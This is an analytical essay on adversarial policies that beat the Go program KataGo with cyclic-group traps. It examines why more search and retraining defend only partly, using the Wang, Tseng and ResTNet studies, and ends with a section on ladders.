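The adversary's training also suggests that the distance between the last move that could save a group and the group's capture matters. About two-fifths of the way through training, the adversary was already winning consistently against KataGo without search by capturing large groups, often not cyclic ones, that KataGo could usually have saved until the move before the capture. These attacks almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched to cyclic groups, but it began to win consistently against stronger search only near the end of training, when it had learned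 to increase this distance. Successful attacks at that level seemed to need a distance of at least three moves.

KataGo does not defend the group because its network rates the group as safe. This is not the horizon effect in the narrower sense, in which a program plays delaying moves that push an inevitable loss beyond its search horizon. KataGo has not detected a loss to delay, and the loss isn't inevitable until the last chance to save the group has passed.

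KataGo can look much further than eight plies along lines that its networks favour, so search depth alone doesn't explain why it misses the capture. But to find the capture, it has to examine a line in which the opponent spends several moves attacking a group that appears safe. Its networks probably direct few visits to that line, although the paper doesn't report the number.

KataGo may most resemble Berliner's program after the group is lost. Its estimate swung up and down during the ko fight. The threats and answers could have pushed the capture beyond the search's reach again and restored the favourable estimate, much as sacrificing a pawn hid the loss of the bishop from Berliner's program. But a ko fight can also change who is winning, so the swings alone don't establish that this happened.

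KataGo's main error more closely resembles Rybka's overrating of blocked positions. But KataGo's loss is usually much nearer than Rybka's draws, which could be hundreds of plies away. A search that gave the right line enough visits could find the loss in time to save the group.

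## KataGo given up to one billion visits per move

If KataGo loses its looped group because the search gives too few visits to the line that captures it, a large enough search should find that line. To learn how large, Wang and colleagues first played whole games against KataGo at increasing visit counts. They then gave it individual positions in which one good move would still save the group.

### Whole games

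The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games. The last column gives the range of true win rates that would fit each result, at 95 per cent confidence.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

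With the added rule against early passes, KataGo did about the same at 4,096 visits, losing 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. The fall in KataGo's loss rate from 97 to 82 per cent is too large to be chance, but the fall from 82 to 72 per cent could be, because 50 games are too few to tell those rates apart.

KataGo is far stronger than any person at all of these settings except the first. Wang's team estimates that it passes the best human players at about 128 visits and is rated more than 600 points above them at 512. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The program ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits per move when it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

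Extra search helps much more in ordinary play than against the adversary. The team estimates that increasing visits 50-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000, added about 834 rating points to an earlier KataGo network. A player with that advantage wins about 99 games in 100. Against the adversary, a 2,400-fold increase raised KataGo's share of wins from 3 per cent to 28 per cent.

The result at ten million visits may slightly understate KataGo's strength with that much search. The team ran 1,024 search threads at once to finish the games in a reasonable time. With the same number of visits, a search with more threads tends to play worse because each thread has to choose its path before the others have returned their results.

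Some of KataGo's wins, however, came from the adversary's mistakes. Pelrine reviewed 50 games against KataGo at one million visits per move, of which the adversary lost nine. In five of those, the adversary had already trapped the group and was certain to win with correct play, but then made a mistake that let KataGo break out. KataGo had therefore let the trap close in 46 of the 50 games, or 92 per cent.

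These mistakes came from the adversary's assumption that KataGo plays without search. The team replayed the five positions with an adversary that ran a small search to predict each of KataGo's replies. It found the winning move in two positions with 10 visits per prediction, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. A better model of the victim would probably have raised the 82 per cent considerably, and one that used little compute would have raised it somewhat. Predicting replies with 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with KataGo's million.

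### Winning more without seeing more

KataGo wins more often when it searches more, but this doesn't prove that its search finds the trap. Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons for the higher win rate.

The adversary predicts KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network alone, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The team measured this effect with an older version of the adversary, trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. When it used the network's raw predictions, it won fewer games as KataGo's search increased. When it ran a full copy of KataGo's search to predict each reply, it won every game. Running the full copy takes so much computation that the team could try it only at modest visit counts, but over that range bad predictions caused the whole decline.

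KataGo with ten million visits also plays differently from any opponent the adversary faced in training, where KataGo used at most 131,072 visits per move. An attack can fail against an unfamiliar opponent even if that opponent is no better at recognizing it.

Finally, a program that searches more might form fewer loops. The paper compares this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, however well they can tell them apart. Something similar happened partway through the adversary's training, when its win rate against an early, weak KataGo network began to fall. From the games, Pelrine thought that this network judged the traps no better than the stronger networks did. It made many routine defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to rescue the group.

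Testing KataGo without running the adversary avoids all three problems. If KataGo starts from a position in which the loop exists and the trap is nearly closed, neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's tendency to form loops matters. The test then measures only whether the search picks a move that saves the group.

### Positions at the last saving move

Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost to the older adversary while searching 1,600 visits per move. In each game, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. He preferred positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, since many others offer forcing threats that only delay the decision. The team then ran KataGo's search on these positions at six visit counts and recorded which move it ranked first.

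They repeated the test on six shorter traps, where the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake. The adversary attacks, KataGo replies, and the adversary takes the group.

| Visits | Ten positions: saving move | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: losing move | Six three-move traps: saving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
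| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search clearly helps here. Because the position is fixed, the improvement from none to eight can't come from bad predictions by the adversary or from a dislike of loops. These amounts of search are also practical, since at ten million visits per hour, 50,000 visits take about 18 seconds and 500,000 take about three minutes.

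More visits did not always improve KataGo's choice of move. In one position it ranked the saving move first at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive move at 100,000 and returned to the saving move at 250,000. Inconclusive moves were typically strong threats that the adversary had to answer but that left the main question unresolved. Choosing one doesn't lose the game, because KataGo can search again on its next turn.

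The results for the three-move traps are harder to explain, because a shorter trap should be easier to see. KataGo solved none of the six at 5,000 visits and only two at 100,000. At 250,000 and 500,000 visits it did about equally well on both sets. One trap was still unsolved at 500,000 visits. KataGo also failed to solve it with one million, but found the saving move with 2.5 million and again with ten million.

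The positions are limited as evidence because they came from an adversary that had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits. KataGo with 500,000 visits was searching about 2,000 times as much as those opponents. The fully trained adversary produces positions that are harder for KataGo.

### A billion visits

For the last test, the team took five random games in which the fully trained adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits. Pelrine again found KataGo's last chance to win in each, and KataGo searched the position with one billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

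At an hour per ten million visits, a billion-visit search would take about four days. Playing a 300-move game this way would take KataGo more than a year and a half. The team estimates that a billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. The adversary had set the same traps with 600 visits per move. The missed moves also mattered a great deal, since the game records on *Adversarial policies in Go* show that the adversary won the five games by 97.5 to 189.5 points.

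KataGo failed in all five positions with a billion visits, which is strong evidence that a search of that size is not enough in general. But five positions are too few to estimate accurately how often it fails, and it might still solve up to about half of all such traps. KataGo had also already failed in all five with a million visits, so the sample leaves out the traps it had escaped at that level. Nobody knows whether KataGo would have reached these positions if it had used a billion visits on every earlier move.

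### Longer traps for stronger search

The difference between the two sets of positions suggests that the adversary had learned to hide the capture better. Pelrine had the impression from the games that the decisive mistake now came earlier, and the team checked this by counting.

The researchers sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 of the fully trained adversary's wins against it at ten million. The mean number of moves to capture was 6.36 in the first group (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 in the second (standard deviation 2.69). If the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one of 70 such comparisons (p = 0.0143). Six games in the first group had three-move traps, which are shown in the table above. No game in the second group had a trap shorter than five moves.

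The increase itself is more certain than its size, which could be anything from about half a move to three and a half moves, given only 25 games on each side. The sample is also subject to a selection effect, because it contains only games that the adversary won, and a search of ten million visits presumably catches the short traps first. Wang and colleagues argue that this can't matter much, since the adversary won about three-quarters of the games (76.7 per cent in the appendix, 72 in the main text).

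That argument seems too quick. Removing the six three-move traps, about a quarter of the first group, raises the group's mean from 6.36 to 7.42, so selection could explain half of the difference if KataGo's wins at ten million visits were exactly the games with the shortest traps. The real effect is probably smaller, because more than half of KataGo's wins at one million visits came from the adversary's blunders. The method of counting may also add a little, since it includes any delaying moves the victim played, and a victim that searches more might play more of them. One extra threat and its answer would add two moves, which is the whole measured difference.

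The adversary's training history independently supports the team's explanation. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary needed about 200 million training steps to win more than 95 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. It took another 300 million to win reliably against 4,096 visits. For much of that time it was already capturing loops, but its traps were still too short to work against search.

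Part of the reason was that the adversary had learned in its earlier attacks to surround its target with ko fights and with single stones that KataGo could capture on the next move, and it kept doing so. This left KataGo with ways to save the group until almost the last moment. The adversary learned to set longer traps from the results of its training games, because those were the traps that won against a victim that searched.

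Gleave and colleagues found that once the adversary could beat 4,096 visits, it needed only a little more training data to beat each stronger victim, though the data took more compute to generate as the victim's search grew. The adversary won 65 per cent of its games against 4,096 visits after 750 of its eventual 2,223 GPU-days of training, and 94 per cent after 1,206. More search therefore requires more compute from both the victim and the attacker, but the attacker doesn't have to train against as many visits as the victim will use. The attack worked against ten million visits after training against no more than 131,072, about 76 times fewer.

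### Why a billion visits can miss an eight-move trap

Chess programs reached a depth of eight plies decades ago, but Go offers many more moves at each turn. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number at about 250. A search that tried every move for eight plies would follow 250^8 lines, or about 1.5 × 10^19. At one visit per line, a billion visits would cover one line in 15 billion.

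The number is smaller late in the game, when stones fill much of the board. Around move 190, when roughly 170 points are empty, it falls to 170^8, or about 7 × 10^17, which is still about 700 million times the limit of one billion visits.

KataGo concentrates its search on the moves that its policy network favours. If it kept ten moves per turn, there would be only 10^8 lines, and a billion visits could follow each of them ten times. If the capture ran entirely through those moves, the search should find it. But if every move that keeps the attack going at one of the adversary's turns ranked eleventh or lower, the group would survive in every line the search examined, and more visits would only reinforce the wrong evaluation. The search also couldn't choose the move that saves KataGo's group if that move ranked outside the top ten.

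The table shows how many moves per turn a search could cover if it divided its visits evenly among all the lines.

| Visits | Moves per turn, three plies deep | Moves per turn, eight plies deep |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 million | 100 | 6 |
| 10 million | 215 | 7.5 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 (more than exist) | 13 |

A search eight plies deep can cover about three moves per turn with 4,096 visits and about 13 with a billion, which is why huge increases in search can change so little. Alpha-beta pruning could cut the full eight-ply search to about 250^4, or four billion lines, but only if it tried the strongest reply first at nearly every turn. KataGo's networks would have to supply that ordering, but they rate the group as safe.

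KataGo divides its visits unevenly, but its selection rule eventually returns to every move. A contributor to *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, therefore overstated the problem in worrying that searching by the policy network's probabilities leaves a program "100% blind to something the policy network doesn't see". But the delay can have the same effect. In the earlier worked example of that rule, the search took about 16 billion visits to reach a line with two unlikely moves, each of which looked slightly worse than its alternatives.

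The delay is shorter if KataGo evaluates all of the adversary's moves as equally bad, which may happen when it estimates its own winning chances at above 99 per cent. Visits are then proportional to the priors, and a line that needs three attacking moves with priors of one in a thousand each gets about one visit in a billion. Such a line can fit within eight plies, since the adversary makes four of those moves. The true priors may be higher or lower, but the calculation shows how a search of a billion visits can barely reach a line that contains a few low-prior moves.

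The network probably gives these moves a low probability because of its error about the loop. If it counts the group's liberties more than once, as Wu suggested in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a move that fills one of them looks like a wasted turn. The value network also still rates the position as good for KataGo after the first and second attacking moves, and often after the third, so the search has no early evidence that the line deserves more visits. KataGo's saving move looks no better than a dozen other moves that also seem to win.

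Even after the search finds the capture, that result has to outweigh the earlier ones. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* measured this in artificial games, using an older search without neural networks. The deeper the researchers placed the opponent's winning strategy, the more time the search spent in the losing half of the tree.

The unsolved three-move trap is the best evidence that depth is not the main obstacle. One million visits, spread evenly, are enough to try 100 moves at each of three turns, and a search that kept ten moves per turn would need only 1,000 lines. KataGo failed with one million visits, so it must have used nearly all of them elsewhere, or rated the positions along the way so highly that the few bad results didn't change its choice.

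Distance still matters, because each extra turn is another point at which the search can neglect the right move. The early-pass trick shows how easily search corrects an error when the loss is very close. Without search, KataGo passed in 247 of 250 games, although the adversary could end the game and win by passing in reply. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, and so was as confident as it is about its loops. Yet 8 visits per move cut the adversary's win rate to 15 per cent, and with 32 or more the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. Once both players have passed, the rules decide the result, so the search doesn't depend on the network's estimate.

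| Attack | Distance to the loss | Visits KataGo needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | The adversary's next move | About 32 |
| Three-move loop traps (six) | 3 moves | Between 5,000 and 2.5 million |
| Traps that beat one million visits (five) | Probably about 8 moves | More than 1 billion |

The distance in the last row is an estimate, since the mean of 8.36 comes from games against KataGo at ten million visits per move. The attacks also differ in ways other than length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

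Researchers have discussed whether to call this a horizon problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on defending KataGo, thought that some newer attacks looked like one. On this view, the attack delays the collapse until the network no longer detects a problem, and the moves leading to it then get such low values that the search needs an enormous number of visits to find them. Wu replied that one newer attack, which doesn't rely on a loop, involves no horizon effect. It exploits a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value estimates, and Wu said that search fixes it more easily than the cyclic attack because the blind spot is so short.

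Gwern also suggested studying where the network and the search go wrong in each attack. For the five positions searched with a billion visits, that would mean recording how many visits the saving move and the adversary's best replies received, along with their value estimates. Wang's team reported only the move that KataGo chose. Few visits to the critical replies would show that the search neglected them, while many visits with estimates still favorable to KataGo would show that the evaluation alone was at fault.

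### How much protection search provides

Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions. Search makes KataGo more robust, and no feasible amount of it will make KataGo fully robust.

The position tests support the first conclusion better than the win rates do, since they remove the effects of the adversary's bad predictions. Giving KataGo more time protects it well against old attacks but much less against one trained for the purpose. Three minutes per move would have saved KataGo in eight out of ten games from the traps of an adversary that had trained with little search. When the adversary had trained with more search, KataGo still lost most of its games with over an hour per move.

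The second conclusion is consistent with the theory that unlimited search would find every forced loss. The team accepts that theory but argues that, "short of revolutionary progress in hardware", more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. Even a thousandfold increase beyond a billion visits would widen an evenly divided eight-ply search only from 13 moves per turn to about 32. Hardware that delivered such an increase would also make it cheaper to train the next adversary.

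Both conclusions apply to one network and one way of distributing visits. If the network rated the attacking moves moderately likely, or detected a doomed loop a few moves sooner, the same search would need far fewer visits. KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022. *Beyond the Board* reports that a year later, a new adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits, but only 27 per cent at 65,536.

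## KataGo retrained against the attack

KataGo's retraining on looped groups, which began in December 2022, might also make search a better defence. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests this. In 2023 and 2024, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against four networks designed or retrained to resist the attack, and measured how often the adversaries won.

### Three definitions of robustness

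The paper's first definition, human robustness, compares the program with an ordinary skilled player. A hypothetical observer who knows where the program will go wrong lets the player choose the move at that point, without explaining the danger. If the player would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The word "intentionally" excludes success that comes from lucky habits. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can accidentally defeat an adversary that needs those stones later.

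None of the four networks meets this standard. An amateur can stop the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop. The inner group has few liberties, and the adversary cannot defend it.

Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. At the 50 per cent level, it is the least computation that can train an adversary to win half its games against the victim while using no more computation per move than the victim does. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment can only set an upper limit. The computation used to train the victim is always such a limit, because a copy of the victim would win half the games.

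Inference-compute robustness measures how fast the victim's win rate rises as it searches more. Extra search should help a strong program against almost any opponent, so Tseng's team compare the rise with a baseline in which the victim plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim lacks this kind of robustness. The overall measure uses the adversary against which the victim improves most slowly, so the victim fails if even one attack withstands extra search.

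### Training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. They added more positions as Go players found other kinds of loop, and the share of games starting from them grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary stopped winning, but further training let it adapt. In 2023 Wang's team trained a version that won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another version won 65 per cent against the December 2023 network at the same setting.

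In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack, and from a newer one that didn't use loops, to KataGo's training. By May the adversary that had won 65 per cent of its games was winning only 3 per cent. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which won 75 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network by creating larger, oblong loops. The team started from an earlier adversary and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, and it was still improving when they stopped. Including the earlier adversary's training, this took 9 per cent as much computation as training the victim.

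The figures of 47, 65 and 75 per cent each come from a different adversary, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. The team suspect that the adversary trained against the December 2023 network had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the team began with the June 2022 network, which had not trained on these positions. They trained it against the original adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new victim, and repeated this nine times. Whenever the victim trained, it played 18 per cent of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

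The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With at least 16 visits per move, each victim could usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, won 59 per cent of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat, since the June 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits.

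All nine adversaries captured loops. They differed mainly in the group inside the loop, which was very large in the second round, small in the fourth to sixth, and tied up in ko fights in the seventh and eighth. The ninth adversary made a compact diamond. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but training the network against one variation did not reliably protect it from the next.

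### A vision transformer

The third defence changes the type of network. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, all the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks. The team instead used a vision transformer, which compares two-by-two patches of points anywhere on the board.

The team trained one from scratch by self-play, finishing in January 2024. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and slightly above them with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

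Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against this network at 512 visits. After training against it, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. This additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim, and the adversary's training as a whole used more than four times as much compute as the victim's.

For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network in the same way. The adversary made for the transformer also beat this network easily, so it was not exploiting a fault peculiar to transformers. A deeper transformer might still do better, but the 16-layer network also misjudged a loop on an 11-by-11 board, where it had much less distance to cover.

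### What sixteen times more search achieves

The table shows how often each adversary won as the victim's search doubled four times, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. The adversaries used 600 visits throughout.

| Victim | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 70 rating points |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 37 rating points |
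| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | 59% | 42% | 30 rating points |
| Transformer, January 2024 | Not given | 78% | Unknown |

The last column gives the win rates on the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. Against the December 2023 network, the adversary's odds fell from about 1.86:1 to about 0.37:1, a fivefold drop equal to 280 points, or 70 per doubling.

The undefended June 2022 network gained about 40 points per doubling of visits between 4,096 and ten million. Wang and colleagues' estimate for an earlier KataGo network in ordinary play works out to nearly 150 points per doubling. The retraining therefore reduced the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits, but it did not clearly make each doubling of search more valuable. Tseng's team compared their results with the self-play baseline and similarly concluded that none of the defended networks has strong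 inference-compute robustness against the strongest adversaries.

The December 2023 network looks best partly because a more dangerous adversary was available than the one trained against it. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, despite never having trained against that network.

If these rates continued, the December 2023 network would need about two million visits per move to hold the adversary in the table to a 5 per cent win rate, and the May 2024 network about two billion. These figures are rough, because each rests on only two measurements and the benefit of search can increase in jumps. But they show that sixteen times more search can still fall far short of a complete defence.

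One likely explanation is that retraining helps mainly with loops like those KataGo has trained on. The network now evaluates these correctly with little search, but when the adversary finds a kind of loop that the network still misjudges, KataGo needs almost as much search as before. The paper doesn't test this directly. Doing so would require measuring how many visits the critical moves received before and after training.

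### Attacks that more search does stop

Search was a much better defence against three other adversaries. Two of them attacked the nine-round victim, but neither had trained against the victims from the earlier rounds.

The first of these is the "atari" attack. A group is in atari when it has one liberty left, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state. It also encourages the victim to build bamboo joints, shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner normally plays on the other to connect the stones. In a game described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears on move 24, and by move 102 the joints are part of a large loop.

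The adversary then surrounds the loop and threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects it, as it would in a normal game, but the move removes a liberty the loop needs. The adversary captures the whole loop on its next move. The victim could have avoided this by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

This attack won 81 per cent of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, a moderately large search. The victim gained nearly 270 rating points each time its visits doubled, well above the gain in ordinary play. Even with 512 visits, the nine-round victim plays Go far better than the adversary does, so the attack exposes a real weakness.

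A second adversary passes for its first few moves and then sets up a different loop. Its win rate fell from 91 per cent at 512 visits to 5 per cent at 4,096. When it plays Black, it depends on a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply, because a pass would end the game in KataGo's favour.

The "gift" attack, which won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, does not use a loop at all. It exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board:

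1. KataGo needlessly adds a stone beside one of its own, leaving two stones that the adversary can capture.
2. The adversary captures both with a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to take that stone back, but doing so would recreate the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it.
4. The delay lets the adversary rescue a group that had been dead.

KataGo's network receives information about the rules and about which moves superko forbids. But KataGo's developer reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the network's predictions in gift attack positions don't change when the superko rule does. The developer's best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from normal games, where the same shape occurs fairly often but the order of moves usually makes it harmless. The gift attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more. After the February 2024 additions to KataGo's training,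 the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Why some attacks survive

The number of moves between the victim's last chance to escape and its loss may separate the attacks that survive from those that fade. In the atari example, the capture comes on the next move, and KataGo's developer describes the gift attack as a blind spot of two or three moves. In one published game with a surviving type of attack, a retrained KataGo lost its loop seven moves after its last chance to save it. The presence of a loop doesn't separate the two groups, because the atari and passing adversaries both use loops.

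This would fit the earlier worked example, in which the search reached one unlikely move after about 2,500 visits but needed billions to reach a second. If the final capture is the only move KataGo misses in the atari attack, a search of 4,096 visits would often find it, but a search of 512 often would not. A longer attack can contain several moves to which the network gives a low probability, so sixteen times more search may not be enough.

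That explanation is an inference, because *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* does not report how many moves these adversaries need to make a capture, or the priors of their attacking moves. The passing adversary is the hardest case to explain, because nothing published shows whether its traps are short.

Tseng's team offer two possible explanations based on training. One is that the surviving attacks simply received more of it:

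| Adversary | Total training, including inherited training | Result with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 1,401 GPU-days | Fades |
| Gift | 1,865 GPU-days | Fades |
| Passing | 2,434 GPU-days | Fades |
| Against KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 GPU-days | Survives |
| Against KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 GPU-days | Survives |
| Ninth-round adversary | 7,337 GPU-days | Survives |

These six fit the pattern neatly, but the original adversary beat undefended KataGo at ten million visits after only 2,223 GPU-days of training. The compute needed evidently depends on the victim.

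The other explanation is where each adversary's training started. The three that survive deeper search all developed from adversaries that could already beat a network using a lot of search. The atari and gift adversaries started from an early version that could beat KataGo only when KataGo barely searched, and they may have learned a short trick that was hard to extend. But the passing adversary started from the finished original adversary and still failed against deeper search.

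Both explanations are compatible with the one based on distance. The original adversary learned to set longer traps during its training, so more training or a better start could help by producing longer traps. All the adversaries in the table trained against opponents using at most about a thousand visits, and three of them still won many games against opponents using 65,536 visits.

It is also hard to tell when an attack has reached its limit. The atari adversary's progress had stalled by the end of its training, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. Two attacks fail against the nine-round victim at 4,096 visits, but that doesn't show the victim is safe there, because the ninth-round adversary wins most of its games against the same network.

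### ResTNet

A different research group tried combining the two network designs. *ResTNet*, posted in October 2024, presented the combination as a defence against adversarial attacks in Go. The version published at a 2025 conference, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by Ju, Wu and colleagues, has a broader aim. Its network alternates convolutional blocks, which suit local shapes, with transformer blocks.

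The order of the blocks mattered. On a 9-by-9 board, a network with only transformer blocks won about 40 per cent of its games against a set of KataGo networks, and one with only convolutional blocks won about 55 per cent. The best mixture repeated two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, and won about 61 per cent.

For the full-sized board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. They tested both against the original cyclic adversary, playing 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a loop. The attack succeeded in 70.44 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against the mixed network. The mixed network also predicted more accurately whether looped groups would live or die.

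This is good evidence that the mixed design evaluates these particular loops better, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapted to it, because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary. Tseng's transformer also did well against the original adversary, until a newly trained one beat it. The tests don't show how ResTNet's results change with more search, either.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

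KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in an interview published by Go Magic in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because developers have added many examples of them to its training. But Wu considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", since nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every position of this kind.

KataGo is hard to train against the attack because cyclic fights can combine so many different features. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu listed some of them, including the size of the loop, the number and size of its eyes, whether the inner group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ordinary self-play explores similar fights without loops fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to cyclic fights. An adversary needs to find only one combination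 that the network misjudges, and has little reason to look for others after that.

KataGo's networks have changed considerably since Tseng's team ran its tests in 2024, and those tests did not include the larger design that KataGo introduced in May of that year. According to KataGo's training site, contributors released another strong network in March 2026 and a still larger one in April, which the project began using to generate self-play games. KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May, according to the release notes in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

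Transformer networks followed that summer. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, adopted the strongest one and reported in *Transformers are here* that its analysis was much stronger with the same amount of search, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Those may include some fights around loops, but the notice doesn't mention them. There appear to be no published tests of the 2026 networks against newly trained adversaries, so we can't tell from the 2024 win rates how vulnerable KataGo is now.

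A human victory in July 2026 doesn't fill that gap. 김 (2026) reports in *신진서가 꺾은 바둑 AI '카타고'…알파고와 무엇이 다른가* that the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo came from behind to beat KataGo. Shin had a two-stone handicap, and nothing indicates that the win involved a cyclic attack.

In October 2025, KataGo gained an experimental cache, off by default, to help with moves that its search discovers too late. The cache stores what the search learns about a blind spot. If a user analysing a game steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, then steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find that move from there. This could help someone reviewing a lost game find the last move that could have saved it. KataGo can't return to an earlier position during a game, so the cache would help only if the search reached the critical position while there was still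 time to avoid it.

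## Ladders and capture races: searches that answer one question

Go programs also used to misread ladders, in which one player threatens a group on every turn until the group runs out of room. A ladder can take more than sixty plies, compared with about eight for the looped-group captures that KataGo misses. Yet KataGo handles ladders well, because a small separate search works out the result and passes it to the network. A similar search for looped groups seems computationally feasible, but deciding when to run it and how far to trust its answer is harder.

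### How a ladder works

In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari on every turn, and the defender can escape only by extending the group onto its last liberty. In the example below, the first number is the column and the second is the row. White has a stone on 3-3. Black has stones on 2-3, 3-2 and 4-2, and moves first.

| Ply | Move | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black 3-4 | 4-3 |
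| 2 | White 4-3 | 4-4, 5-3 |
| 3 | Black 5-3 | 4-4 |
| 4 | White 4-4 | 4-5, 5-4 |
| 5 | Black 4-5 | 5-4 |
| 6 | White 5-4 | 5-5, 6-4 |

After ply 6, the end of White's group has the same shape as after ply 2, but one column further right and one row higher. Black has to choose the correct side each time. If Black played 4-4 on ply 3, White would extend to 5-3 and have three liberties, too many for Black to give atari on the next move.

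With no other stones in the way, the ladder continues to the opposite corner of a 19-by-19 board. Black fills the last liberty on ply 63 and captures 32 stones.

If a white stone is added on 10-10, seven columns and seven rows from where the ladder starts, White's group connects to it on ply 26. The group then has three liberties, so it escapes. Wang and colleagues note that a failed ladder usually leaves the attacker disastrously overextended, with weak stones all along the path.

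A ladder breaker is a stone that makes a ladder fail. A player can add one later in the game, ideally with a move that also threatens something else. The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) shows ladders and ladder breakers in games between professionals and strong amateurs, and warns that misreading one can lose the game.

### ELF OpenGo's mistakes

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested how well Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero learned ladders. They collected 100 games containing ladders from a server where Go programs play each other, and took the decisive position from each. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions of it. They then measured how often the program chose a wrong move at different stages of its training when it searched with 1,600 or 6,400 visits.

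The error rate fluctuated considerably, but it generally fell while the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, stayed the same. When the team cut the learning rate, the program got worse at ladders before recovering. It still made mistakes late in a training run of about 20 million games. Using 6,400 visits instead of 1,600 generally reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The paper plots the error rates without listing them. Every test position came from a game that contained a ladder, so the rates don't measure how often the program misreads ladders in ordinary games.

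The program's estimates also dropped suddenly in some of its games against professionals, which the team attributed to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at these points but couldn't keep it.

A search can follow a ladder to the end because each player has only one good move per turn, but it has to keep choosing that move. If 90% of visits continue the ladder at each ply, only about 2 of 1,600 visits get through all 63 plies, or about 8 of 6,400. At 80%, only about one visit in 1.3 million gets through. This may be why extra search helped only partly, although the paper doesn't report where the visits went.

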